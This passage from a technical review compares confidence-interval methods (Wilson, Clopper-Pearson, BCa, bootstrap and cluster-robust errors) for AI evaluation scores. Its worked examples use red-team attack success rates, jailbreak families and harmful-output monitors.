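and the interval is 0.001 to 0.249. In general, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(S, n − S + 1) distribution and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(S + 1, n − S). When S is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when S is n the upper limit is 1.

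This interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Coverage is usually higher because the number of successes must be a whole number and the limits have to be wide enough to reach 95% even at the least favourable rates.

**Jeffreys.** This is a Bayesian interval like the one that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, but it starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each. It runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of

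Beta(S + ½, n − S + ½)

For Example A, the Jeffreys interval is 0.005 to 0.21. In Arawjo's simulations it performed about as well as Wilson's interval, and he made Wilson's the default in his software mainly because he wanted to keep to non-Bayesian methods. But after a zero count, the Jeffreys interval is less conservative than Wilson's. Its upper limit for 0 successes in 20 attacks is 0.12, and if attacks succeeded at that rate, all 20 would still fail about 8% of the time.

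**The pseudo-count bootstrap.** Anglin proposes a repair for the percentile bootstrap that works in the same way as Agresti-Coull:

1. Add λ imaginary successes and λ imaginary failures to the sample. She recommends λ = 1.
2. Draw n + 2λ scores with replacement from the enlarged sample and compute the success rate.
3. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In Example A the enlarged sample has two successes in 22 attempts, and the interval is 0 to 0.23. If all 20 original attempts fail, the enlarged sample has one success in 22, and the interval is 0 to 0.14. That upper limit is a little low, because 20 attacks that each had a 14% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time. But the resamples now include successful attacks, although the red-teamers saw none.

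For a simple success rate, this method has no advantage over a formula. It is more useful for scores such as F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has no simple interval formula. An evaluator testing a monitor that flags harmful outputs would add one imaginary case to each of four groups: harmful outputs flagged, harmful outputs missed, harmless outputs flagged and harmless outputs passed.

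| 95% interval | 1 success in 20 | 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (normal-theory) | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0 |
| BCa, strict count | 0 to 0.15 | undefined |
| BCa, half the ties | 0 to 0.25 | undefined |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.14 |
| Jeffreys | 0.005 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Wilson | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.16 |
| Agresti-Coull | −0.01 to 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
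| Clopper-Pearson | 0.001 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.17 |

Wilson is a good default for a success rate. Clopper-Pearson is safer if a falsely low upper limit could cause harm, as in a decision to release a model, and for 20 attempts its upper limit is only about 0.01 higher than Wilson's. BCa with half the ties happens to do well in the first column but fails in the second, which matters because a red team testing a well-defended model will often get a zero count.

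### Intervals for graded scores

For scores that are fractions or grades, Arawjo recommends a t interval on the logit scale. The logit of a mean s̄ between 0 and 1 is ln[s̄/(1 − s̄)]. It has no upper or lower limit, so an interval computed on that scale and converted back always stays between 0 and 1. The standard construction divides the standard error by s̄(1 − s̄), the factor by which the logit stretches small differences near s̄:

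ln[ s̄/(1 − s̄) ] ± t × SE / [ s̄(1 − s̄) ]

The evaluator converts each limit x back to the original scale by computing 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a rubric from 1 to 5, she first subtracts 1 from each grade and divides the result by 4.

In Example B the mean is 0.17, its logit is −1.59, and the standard error on the logit scale is 0.087/0.141, or 0.62. With the t multiplier of 2.26, the limits are −2.98 and −0.19, which convert back to 0.05 and 0.45. BCa gave nearly the same interval, 0.06 to 0.45, from the exact bootstrap distribution, but the logit interval requires no random numbers and no rule for handling ties. The logit interval extends further above the mean than below it because a mean near 0 has more room above.

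If all the scores are 0, the logit is undefined. Arawjo's software switches to Clopper-Pearson when the interval would have zero width. This is justified when all the scores are 0, even if the scale is not pass-or-fail. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a mean μ larger than its chance of being above 0, so each score is 0 with probability at most 1 − μ, and n independent scores are all 0 with probability at most (1 − μ)ⁿ. The zero-count limit therefore also holds for the mean. Ten harm scores of 0 give an upper limit of 0.31.

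The logit interval does not account for severe responses that are missing from the sample. With ten scores of 0 and ten of 0.05, it runs from 0.015 to 0.040. Its upper limit is barely higher than BCa's and still far below the true mean of 0.074.

### Limits with guaranteed coverage

The simplest interval with guaranteed coverage for independent scores between 0 and 1 is Hoeffding's, which comes from the inequality

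P( μ − s̄ ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The same bound applies to errors in the other direction. Allowing 2.5% for each side and solving for ε gives the interval

s̄ ± √[ ln(40)/(2n) ]

For ten items the margin is 0.43, which gave Example B its upper limit of 0.60. The margin depends only on n, not on how much the scores vary. After 20 failed attacks it gives an upper limit of 0.30, almost twice the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.17.

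Bounds based on betting make better use of the data. Suppose a gambler doubts that the mean is as high as μ. She starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will be lower, so that each score sᵢ multiplies her money by

1 + λ(μ − sᵢ)

where the stake λ is at least 0 and at most 1/(1 − μ), which stops her money from going below zero. If the mean really is μ, each multiplier is 1 on average, so her expected final amount is also 1. Markov's inequality then implies that she ends with 40 or more at most 2.5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore rule out every μ at which the gambler would have reached 40, and the smallest such μ is the upper limit.

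In Example B, a stake of 1.5 on every score gives an upper limit of 0.53, compared with Hoeffding's 0.60. The gambler can change her stake based on earlier scores, but she has to set each stake before seeing the score it applies to. The guarantee would no longer hold if she tried several stakes on the finished data and reported the lowest limit.

When every score is 0, the largest allowed stake makes each multiplier 1/(1 − μ). The bettor's money then reaches 40 when (1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.025, the same equation that gives the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for a zero count. The betting bound can therefore be as tight as the exact method for pass-or-fail data, and it is still valid for graded scores.

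#### Why the scale needs a limit

All these guarantees rely on a known maximum score. Without one, Bahadur and Savage's theorem applies, and an example shows why.

Suppose the score is the money that an AI agent loses on a task, with no upper limit. Any population of tasks could be changed so that the agent loses an enormous sum M on one task in 10,000. An evaluator who samples 20 tasks will miss the change 99.8% of the time and see the same data as before, but the mean loss will have risen by about M/10,000. An interval with 95% coverage in all of these populations has to allow for any size of M, even when the data contain no trace of the large loss. Its upper limit would therefore have to be infinite in roughly 95% of samples.

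A maximum score of 1 removes the difficulty because an outcome with probability q can raise the mean by at most q. To add 0.05 to the mean, unseen severe responses must make up at least 5% of all responses. At 5%, a sample of 20 would include at least one 64% of the time, and a sample of 59 would include at least one 95% of the time.

The harm may be unbounded even though the grading scale has a maximum. If a rubric gives a 1 both to a response that helps someone steal a password and to one that helps someone make a pathogen, a valid interval for the mean grade is a poor guide to the expected damage. The evaluator should count responses in the worst category separately and report a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on their share.

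## How often BCa intervals contain the truth in simulations

Three studies from 2026 used simulations with independent items to measure how often BCa intervals contain the true value. With about 50 fractional scores, 95% BCa intervals for the average contain the true value close to 95% of the time, but for rare pass-or-fail outcomes they contain it far less often. The studies' recommendations differ, largely because they are based on different simulated evaluations.

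### The simulated evaluations

Arawjo simulated three types of scores. The pass-or-fail scores had 12 true success rates, from 2% to 98%. The fractional scores came from 14 distributions, some very skewed and one with 70% zeros. The rubric grades came from 13 distributions, including some concentrated at one end of the scale. He drew 2,000 samples for each combination of distribution and sample size.

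He also tested the intervals on real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark as the population. He drew a small random subset of its questions, computed an interval, and checked whether it contained the model's mean score on all the questions. The data came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection, plus six models that he ran on nine benchmarks.

Anglin simulated pass-or-fail scores on 10 to 250 items, with true success rates from 0.5 to 0.95. She concentrated on high rates because a success in her setting is a text that a classifier labels correctly.

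*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) started from the real results of 19 models on 12 tasks of outlining organs or tumours in scans, and 19 models on 12 tasks of classifying medical images. One of the scores for outlines, the Dice score, measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1, so statistically it resembles the fraction of a task that an agent completes. Textbook distributions fitted the real data poorly, so the team fitted a smooth curve to each model's results on each task, treated that curve as the truth, and drew 10,000 samples from it at each of nine sample sizes from 10 to 250.

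The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. The last column has a formula that needs no resampling.

| Score and target | Test | Items | BCa | Percentile | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, success rate | Arawjo, artificial | 15 | 67.8% | 69.4% | 95.6% (Wilson) |
| | | 30 | 79.2% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| | | 50 | 87.9% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| | | 80 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
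| | | 100 | 92.9% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| Pass or fail, success rate | Arawjo, real | 15 | 83.2% | 85.5% | 96.1% (Wilson) |
| | | 100 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Pass or fail, true rate 0.95 | Anglin | 20 | below 95% | 66% | about 95% (Agresti-Coull) |
| Pass or fail, accuracy | André and colleagues | 10 | 88% | 91% | about 95% (Wilson) |
| Fraction, mean | Arawjo, artificial | 15 | 87.4% | 86.2% | 95.4% (logit t) |
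| | | 50 | 93.4% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| | | 100 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Fraction, mean | Arawjo, real | 15 | 92.2% | 91.6% | 95.9% (logit t) |
| | | 100 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Fraction, mean Dice score | André and colleagues | 10 | 88–89% | 88–89% | 92.5% (t) |
| Rubric grade, mean | Arawjo, artificial | 15 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 96.1% (logit t) |
| | | 50 | 94.1% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Pass or fail, paired difference | Arawjo, artificial | 15 | 55.1% | 62.9% | 99.2% (Bonett-Price) |
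| | | 100 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 96.7% |
| Pass or fail, paired difference | Arawjo, real | 15 | 78.2% | 83.0% | 98.2% (Bonett-Price) |
| | | 100 | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

### Pass-or-fail scores

When every result in a sample of artificial pass-or-fail data agrees, the BCa interval collapses to a single point and misses the true rate. Averaged over Arawjo's twelve rates, this happens in 26.5% of samples of 15, which limits average coverage to at most 73.5% and accounts for about four fifths of BCa's misses.

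The same calculation explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Seven of Arawjo's twelve rates are at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, including 0.02 and 0.98. Only two of Anglin's six rates are 0.9 or above, and none is above 0.95.

| Items | Highest possible average, Arawjo's rates | Highest possible average, Anglin's rates | BCa's actual average, Arawjo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.5% | 88.2% | 67.8% |
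| 30 | 85.9% | 95.7% | 79.2% |
| 50 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 92.9% |

Average coverage therefore depends heavily on which true rates the researcher included. An evaluator should look at the results for rates like the ones she expects, which are extreme for a red team testing a well-defended model.

Anglin found that BCa's coverage was reliably at least 95% with more than 50 items and a true rate below 0.9. It fell short with fewer than 50 items at a rate of 0.9, and with fewer than 75 at 0.95. For BCa too, 95% coverage requires that the chance of all results being the same is at most 5%, which takes at least 59 items at a rate of 0.95 and 149 at 0.98.

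BCa still did better than the percentile interval in her tests. At a true rate of 0.95, the percentile interval rarely reached 95% coverage at any sample size, and with ten items it covered the truth only 38% of the time. (At that rate, all ten items succeed 60% of the time.) When it missed, the whole interval usually lay above the true rate, which makes a classifier look better than it is. Missing in that direction is more dangerous if the classifier monitors for harmful outputs.

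Her pseudo-count bootstrap had coverage of about 95% or more at every true rate and sample size, and its intervals were narrower than BCa's. Adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, instead of one of each, overcorrected, so the upper limit often fell below the true rate when that rate was high.

The formulas can also have low coverage. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage in Anglin's simulations was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 0.95. Nine successes in 11 give an upper limit of 0.949, so the interval just misses the true rate.

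#### Why BCa can do worse than the percentile interval

In Arawjo's smallest samples, BCa covered the true success rate slightly less often than the percentile interval did, even though BCa's correction should help with skewed data. André and colleagues found the same for accuracy measured on ten images.

For example, suppose 3 of 15 attacks succeed. The percentile interval is 0 to 0.40. The BCa interval is 0.07 to 0.47, counting half of the tied replicates as below the estimate. The correction moves the interval up, which is right on average for skewed data, but it also raises the lower limit above zero. If the true rate is 5%, the percentile interval contains it but the BCa interval doesn't. At that rate, about 3% of samples have three successes.

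The BCa interval also depends on how the software counts replicates that tie with the estimate. If it counts only replicates below the estimate, BCa gives 0 to 0.40 in this example, the same as the percentile interval. The formula in André and colleagues' supplement counts every tied replicate as below the estimate, although they say their code follows SciPy's algorithm, which now counts half of them. With 19 correct answers out of 20, counting all the ties gives a lower limit of 0.85 for the accuracy, and counting half gives 0.75. Two studies of "BCa" can therefore differ by a few percentage points of coverage on pass-or-fail data even if neither contains a mistake.

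#### The cost in width

Wilson's interval has better coverage than BCa's, yet on Arawjo's artificial data it was only about 4% wider on average, 0.209 compared with 0.201. BCa's average includes many zero-width intervals, and its other intervals are often wider than Wilson's.

Arawjo also computes an interval score, which for a 95% interval is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the truth. Lower scores are better. The BCa interval averaged 0.464, the percentile interval 0.436 and the Wilson interval 0.244.

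#### Why real benchmarks give milder results

On real pass-or-fail benchmarks, BCa's coverage was 83% with 15 items and 94% with 50. The main reason is probably that the models' success rates were less extreme than those in the artificial data. Wilson intervals, which are widest for rates near one half, averaged 0.246 wide on the real data and 0.209 on the artificial data.

This is limited reassurance for safety evaluators, because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, where models get a fair number of questions both right and wrong. An attack success rate of 2% is much more like Arawjo's artificial cases.

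The test's design may also slightly inflate every method's coverage. At 100 items, every interval that Arawjo tried on real fractional scores had coverage above 96%. When 100 questions make up a sizeable part of a benchmark, their mean tends to be closer to the benchmark's mean than it would be to the mean of an unlimited population. For instance, drawing 100 of 800 questions without repeats shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(7/8), which raises the coverage of a correct 95% interval to about 96%. This increase doesn't apply when an evaluator wants to estimate the mean over all prompts of a kind.

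### Differences between two models

BCa did worst when Arawjo compared two models on the same pass-or-fail items. Each item contributes 1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both pass or both fail. With 15 items, the BCa interval contained the true average difference only 55% of the time, compared with 63% for the percentile interval.

Some of Arawjo's artificial cases are deliberately lopsided. In one, both models pass 90% of items, only the second passes another 8%, and both fail the remaining 2%. In a random sample of 15 items, the two models agree on every item 29% of the time. The bootstrap interval for the difference in pass rates is then 0 to 0, which excludes the true difference of eight percentage points.

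Counting only false alarms would not reveal this fault. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, points out that an interval of 0 to 0 is correct when the true difference is zero but misses any other difference. In Arawjo's simulations, the percentile interval wrongly found a difference between equally good models only 2.3% of the time, below the 5% allowed, but its coverage over all cases was 78%. BCa wrongly found a difference 7.2% of the time, and its overall coverage was 73%.

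BCa also had slightly lower coverage than the percentile interval for paired differences in fractional scores (91.1% against 91.7% with 15 items) and in rubric grades (89.3% against 91.3%). Subtracting one model's score from another's tends to cancel the skewness, so BCa has less to correct, but its two extra estimates still add noise. The logit t interval had about 95% coverage in both cases. For pass-or-fail differences, the Bonett-Price formula's coverage was at least 90% in every combination of scenario and sample size, though with 15 items it was 99%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

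### Fractions and rubric grades

BCa works better for the mean of fractional scores from one model. On Arawjo's artificial data, it beat the percentile interval at every sample size, by 1.2 percentage points with 15 items and 0.7 with 100. With 50 or more items, it also beat the ordinary t interval, and its intervals were narrower. On real data, it reached 95% coverage with 50 items.

André and colleagues confirm the direction of this result. They compared BCa with the percentile interval for the means of nine outline scores and for two measures of classification, at nine sample sizes. BCa had significantly higher coverage in all 99 comparisons, but the gain was often small, since a significance test can detect a tiny improvement with results from up to 228 combinations of model and task. For the mean Dice score with ten images, every bootstrap method had coverage of 88% or 89%, and the percentile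 interval's coverage soon came close to BCa's as samples grew.

The ordinary t interval did better than BCa in the smallest samples, with 92.5% coverage for ten images. With 50 images, and sometimes with 25, BCa was as reliable as the t interval.

Coverage improves more slowly with sample size when scores are more skewed. To reach 92.5% coverage in a typical case, the percentile interval needed about 25 images for the mean Dice score but about 75 for the average distance between the two outlines, which has no upper limit and is much more skewed. Across tasks and scores, the correlation between skewness and slow improvement was 0.69. BCa's acceleration should help most with skewed scores, and the team recommends BCa over the other bootstrap methods for small samples of them.

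The two bootstrap intervals performed equally well on rubric grades, each with 92.1% coverage for 15 items. Arawjo has no results on real rubric grades because he could not find enough large benchmarks that use them.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large-scale evaluations, says that BCa intervals have better coverage than percentile intervals, especially for skewed distributions. The simulations support this for the mean of one model's fractional scores, where BCa coverage is better by about one percentage point, but not for pass-or-fail scores in very small samples or for paired differences.

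#### Averages and worst cases

These figures are averages over many distributions, and coverage was much lower in some cases. For fractional scores, BCa's coverage in Arawjo's simulations averaged 91.8%, but it was 34.5% in the worst combination of distribution and sample size. The logit t interval's coverage never fell below 90.4%, probably partly because it switches to Clopper-Pearson when it would otherwise have zero width, which the bootstrap methods don't do. For rubric grades, the lowest coverage was 80.9% for BCa and 93.8% for the logit t interval.

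André and colleagues found that most of their worst cases for the mean Dice score involved outliers, a few images on which the model did far worse than usual. A small sample may contain none of these images or too many.

These results may understate how well BCa performs, because they count misses on both sides together, while the theory predicts an improvement on each side separately. On the interval score, which penalizes smaller misses less, BCa does better for fractional scores (0.180, where lower is better) than the percentile (0.187) and t (0.192) intervals. The logit t interval does better still, at 0.169.

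### Scores without a simple formula

The case for the bootstrap is stronger for scores such as F1, which have no simple interval formula. Anglin simulated F1 for classifiers with precision and recall between 0.5 and 0.95. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that get flagged. One text in ten was a true case, so a sample of 30 texts had about three true cases. She drew 1,000 samples at each size from 30 to 500.

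With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 95%. The pseudo-count bootstrap's coverage was almost always about 95%. These simulations did not include BCa intervals for F1. André and colleagues tested BCa on F1 and found it better than the percentile interval in small samples, but they did not test the pseudo-count bootstrap. On present evidence, the pseudo-count bootstrap is the safer choice for F1 because its coverage stayed close to 95% when true cases were scarce.

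BCa also did better than the percentile interval for AUC in small samples. For a monitor, AUC is the chance that a random harmful output gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. But both methods did badly on average precision, another measure of how well a model ranks cases, when the team computed it for each class and then averaged over classes. This was the only case in the study where the basic interval did better. The team suspects that the usual estimate of average precision is too high. The basic interval can correct for a simple bias because it reflects the replicates around the estimate.

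### Medians

BCa's most surprising failure in the medical-image study was on the median. More data normally improves a bootstrap method's coverage, but BCa's coverage of the median got worse as the samples grew. The percentile interval's coverage was adequate.

The first problem is the acceleration, *a*, which depends on how the score changes when one item is left out. With 48 untied scores, leaving out any of the lower 24 makes the median equal to the 25th score, and leaving out any of the upper 24 makes it equal to the 24th. The 48 recomputed medians take only two values, 24 times each, so the cubes in the acceleration formula cancel and *a* is exactly zero, however skewed the scores are. If the two middle scores are equal, *a* is 0/0, as it was for the median of Example B. With an odd number of scores, the recomputed medians take at most three values. André and colleagues add that the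 calculation can be numerically unstable.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) applied BCa to the median of 48 paired differences, on the grounds that a small sample may need an asymmetric interval. BCa's acceleration term cannot provide that asymmetry for a median of 48 numbers.

The percentile interval is the better choice for a median, but a median is rarely the right statistic for a safety evaluation. In Example B, the median is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the worst response scored 0.4 instead of 0.9.

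### Should evaluators avoid the bootstrap below 100 items?

Arawjo's advice to avoid bootstrap intervals below 100 items is sound for pass-or-fail scores, and if anything the threshold is too low. With a true rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance that all 100 attempts fail, so BCa coverage can't exceed 87%. Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the percentile interval. Wilson's interval avoids the problem and is no harder to compute.

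The advice is stricter than the results justify for fractional scores. BCa intervals contained the truth 93.4% of the time with 50 artificial scores and 95.2% with 50 real ones, so their errors were modest compared with those on 15 pass-or-fail items, where coverage was 68%. André and colleagues would accept BCa for means of fractional scores in fairly small samples. They consider the percentile interval the most robust method across settings, but warn against relying on any one default, including SciPy's choice of BCa.

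But an evaluator estimating the mean of bounded scores gains little from BCa, even with 50 items. The logit t interval had 95% coverage with 15 or more items and was only about 11% wider than BCa on average. Arawjo makes a partial exception for the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the resampled scores. It had 95.3% coverage for 15 rubric grades but only 88.8% for 15 fractional scores, so it is no better in general.

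Arawjo's threshold comes from tests on means and differences between means, so it may not apply to scores such as AUC. For those scores, BCa is a reasonable choice with 50 or more items if both classes are well represented. With 50 images, the percentile interval did unusually badly on balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in 23 cases, 18 of which involved data sets with very unequal classes. A test of a monitor on 50 outputs, three of them harmful, has the same weakness and mainly needs more harmful outputs.

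## Related tasks and repeated runs

The coverage figures for BCa come from simulations with independent items, but evaluators often write items in families. A red-teamer might take five jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and write 20 versions of each. Evaluators also run the same item several times. Either way, the results table has many more rows than independent observations.

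Suppose every version of two of the jailbreaks works and no version of the other three does. The attack success rate is then 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Resampling the 100 rows gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 0.049. But a fresh evaluation would start with five new jailbreaks, each of which works or doesn't, so the score could easily be 0.20 or 0.60. The standard error that accounts for drawing new jailbreaks is √(0.4 × 0.6/5), or 0.22, more than four times as large.

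Resampling rows treats them as 100 unrelated jailbreaks. BCa can't fix this because its two corrections only change which percentiles are taken from the bootstrap replicates, and the replicates themselves are too close together.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of items or runs that share a source and tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

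ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the clusters' true averages, and σ_w² is the variance of scores within a cluster. In the jailbreak example, ρ is 1 because the jailbreak determines the result. If ρ is 0, items from the same cluster are no more alike than items from different clusters.

The average of m scores from one cluster has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. If σ² is the total variance, this equals (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Averaging over several independent clusters of equal size, with n items in all, gives

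Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would estimate the score equally well. With 5 sources of 20 items each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 100 items have an effective sample size of about 10. Writing more versions of the same five jailbreaks would hardly help, because the effective sample size for five sources with that correlation cannot exceed 5/0.5 = 10.

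A small correlation can also increase the variance greatly if the clusters are large. With 1,000 items per source, a ρ of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11.

Measured correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. It was about 0.74 for grade-school maths problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, the median ρ across 129 AI systems was 0.034. An evaluator therefore can't infer the design effect just from knowing that her items share sources.

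### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for clusters without estimating ρ separately. In steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every score.
2. Add up these differences within each cluster, to get one total T_c per cluster.
3. Square the totals, add them up, take the square root and divide by n.

SE = √(ΣT_c²) / n

In the jailbreak example, the totals are 12 for each of the two successful jailbreaks and −8 for each of the other three. Their squares add up to 480, and √480/100 is 0.22, as expected. If differences within a cluster tend to cancel, the totals stay small and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

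Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on reading and maths benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. If all passages had the same number of questions, that would imply a ρ just over 0.5. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, where each maths question appears in ten languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

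Two adjustments matter when there are only five clusters instead of DROP's 588. The evaluator should multiply the squared standard error by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replace 1.96 with the t multiplier for G clusters instead of n items. For five jailbreaks, the standard error becomes 0.245 and the multiplier 2.78. The interval is 0.40 ± 0.68, which covers the whole scale from 0 to 1, so five all-or-nothing jailbreaks reveal very little about jailbreaks in general.

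### What counts as a cluster

Items can share sources at several levels, since two prompts may come from the same template and two templates from the same author. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes the trade-off in choosing which level to cluster at. Clusters that are too fine separate related items, which makes intervals too narrow, and adding items from the same sources makes the error worse. The standard error becomes noisy if the clusters are so coarse that only a few remain. One rule of thumb is to use the coarsest level, which is risky when that level has few clusters. A more cautious rule is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error.

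Evaluators can also report results for more than one level of resampling. *SameFact* (2026) tests whether models respond consistently to the same safety facts in different interfaces. It resampled matched pairs of prompts, keeping all the repeated runs for each pair, and then repeated the analysis with the 43 families of prompt templates as clusters.

A category is not a cluster if every repetition of the evaluation would include it in the same proportion. Qiu showed this with 500 maths problems grouped by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals had 58% coverage when each sample took its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, and 99% coverage when each sample had the same mix of groups. So an evaluator who always tests the same ten harm categories should keep their shares fixed and look for clusters within them.

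### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap needs only a small change to the ordinary procedure:

1. Draw G clusters at random from the G observed clusters, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Keep every item and run in each cluster drawn. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its rows twice.
3. Compute the score on the combined rows.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

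In the two-stage bootstrap, also called the hierarchical bootstrap, the evaluator first draws clusters, then draws rows with replacement from each drawn cluster, as many as the cluster has.

For BCa, the bias correction comes from the cluster-bootstrap replicates in the usual way. For the acceleration *a*, the jackknife has to delete whole clusters instead of single items. The formula for *a* stays the same, except that the number of clusters G replaces n, and θ̂₍g₎, the score without cluster g, replaces the score without item i.

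Software that deletes one row at a time makes *a* too small. Suppose the evaluator in Example B had run each of her ten prompts five times, and each prompt had scored the same every time. She would have learned nothing new about other prompts, so *a* should stay at 0.110, but deleting single rows gives 0.110/√5, or 0.049. If the clusters are the same size and the score is a mean, she can avoid the problem by averaging each cluster and giving only those averages to the ordinary BCa function.

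Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, tested BCa with whole-cluster resampling and a jackknife of this kind in July 2026. It made no measurable difference for the accuracy of a simulated classifier on 100 to 400 inputs, but it raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

### Several runs per item

Repeated runs are a special case of clustering in which each item is a cluster. For example, an evaluation might have 30 items with 5 runs each, a between-item variance of 0.05 and a within-item variance of 0.15. The average of five runs on one item then has variance 0.05 + 0.15/5 = 0.08 across the population of items, so the true standard error of the score is √(0.08/30), or 0.052.

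| Calculation | Variance used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 150 runs as independent | 0.20/150 | 0.037 |
| Average the runs on each item, then use the 30 averages | 0.08/30 | 0.052 |
| Resample items, then runs within items | 0.104/30 | 0.059 |
| Uncertainty about these 30 items only | 0.15/150 | 0.032 |

The value 0.037 is too small for the wider target and too large for the narrower one. With ρ = 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the correct value for the wider target is 0.037 × √2 ≈ 0.052.

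The two-stage bootstrap gives 0.059 because it counts the random variation between runs twice. That variation already accounts for 0.03 of the 0.08 variance among the 30 observed averages, and drawing runs again within each item adds another 0.024. (The second amount is smaller because a bootstrap of five runs gives only 4/5 of the correct variance.) The cluster bootstrap counts the variation once and gives about 0.051, which is slightly low because it treats the 30 items as the whole population.

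How much this matters depends on ρ. In Indeed's simulation, ρ was only 0.025, so almost all the variance came from the runs. With 200 inputs and 5 runs each, the cluster bootstrap had 95.2% coverage. The two-stage bootstrap had 98.9% coverage, and its intervals were about 30% wider. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median ρ of 0.74. In simulations based on three of those models, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The two-stage bootstrap covered the success rate on new problems 94.9% to 95.6% of the time, and the cluster bootstrap 93.5% to 94.8%.

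Treating runs as independent was a much larger mistake. In the same simulations, the resulting intervals covered the success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. On the real data, they were typically half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems in the data.

Sometimes the individual results are no longer available. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept only the overall rate across 670 responses to 52 prompts for some of its measurements. It reported a Wilson interval with n = 52, which assumes that all responses to a prompt agree. This interval is roughly 3.6 times as wide as one with n = 670. It is probably wider than necessary, but overstating the uncertainty is safer than understating it.

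Reducing the five runs to one by majority vote changes the quantity being estimated. If a model succeeds on 70% of runs regardless of the item, it succeeds on a majority of three runs 78% of the time. Indeed's intervals for majority votes of three covered the single-run accuracy only 6.7% of the time.

#### More runs or more items

Repeating runs reduces only the within-item part of the variance, so unlimited runs can divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b². In the example with 30 items this limit is 4. One run per item gives a standard error of 0.082, five runs give 0.052, and no number of runs can get below 0.041. In Zhou and colleagues' data the median limit was 1.34, which means that endless repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. The models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, which left little run-to-run luck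 to average away. (The team used a low temperature, and a higher one would probably leave more.)

New items cost more than new runs, which can justify some repetition anyway. If each item costs c_p to create and each run costs c_g, the number of runs per item that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

R* = √[ (σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_p/c_g) ]

If an item costs as much as 12 runs, the variances above give R* = √(3 × 12) = 6. Two or three runs per item are usually worthwhile whatever the value of R*, because σ_b² and σ_w² can't be separated with only one run per item.

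These formulas assume that runs on an item are independent of each other. Red-teamers who learn from their earlier attempts break that assumption.

### Anglin's experiment with nested texts

Anglin tested intervals for a classifier that labels several texts from each person, as a safety monitor does when it reads many messages from each user. She simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied across people, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so ρ was about 0.11. She then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people.

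With 30 texts per person, Agresti-Coull intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect was about 4.2, so those intervals were about half as wide as they should have been.

Her formula-based remedy is to put a smaller n into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula:

n* = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × (1.96/t)²

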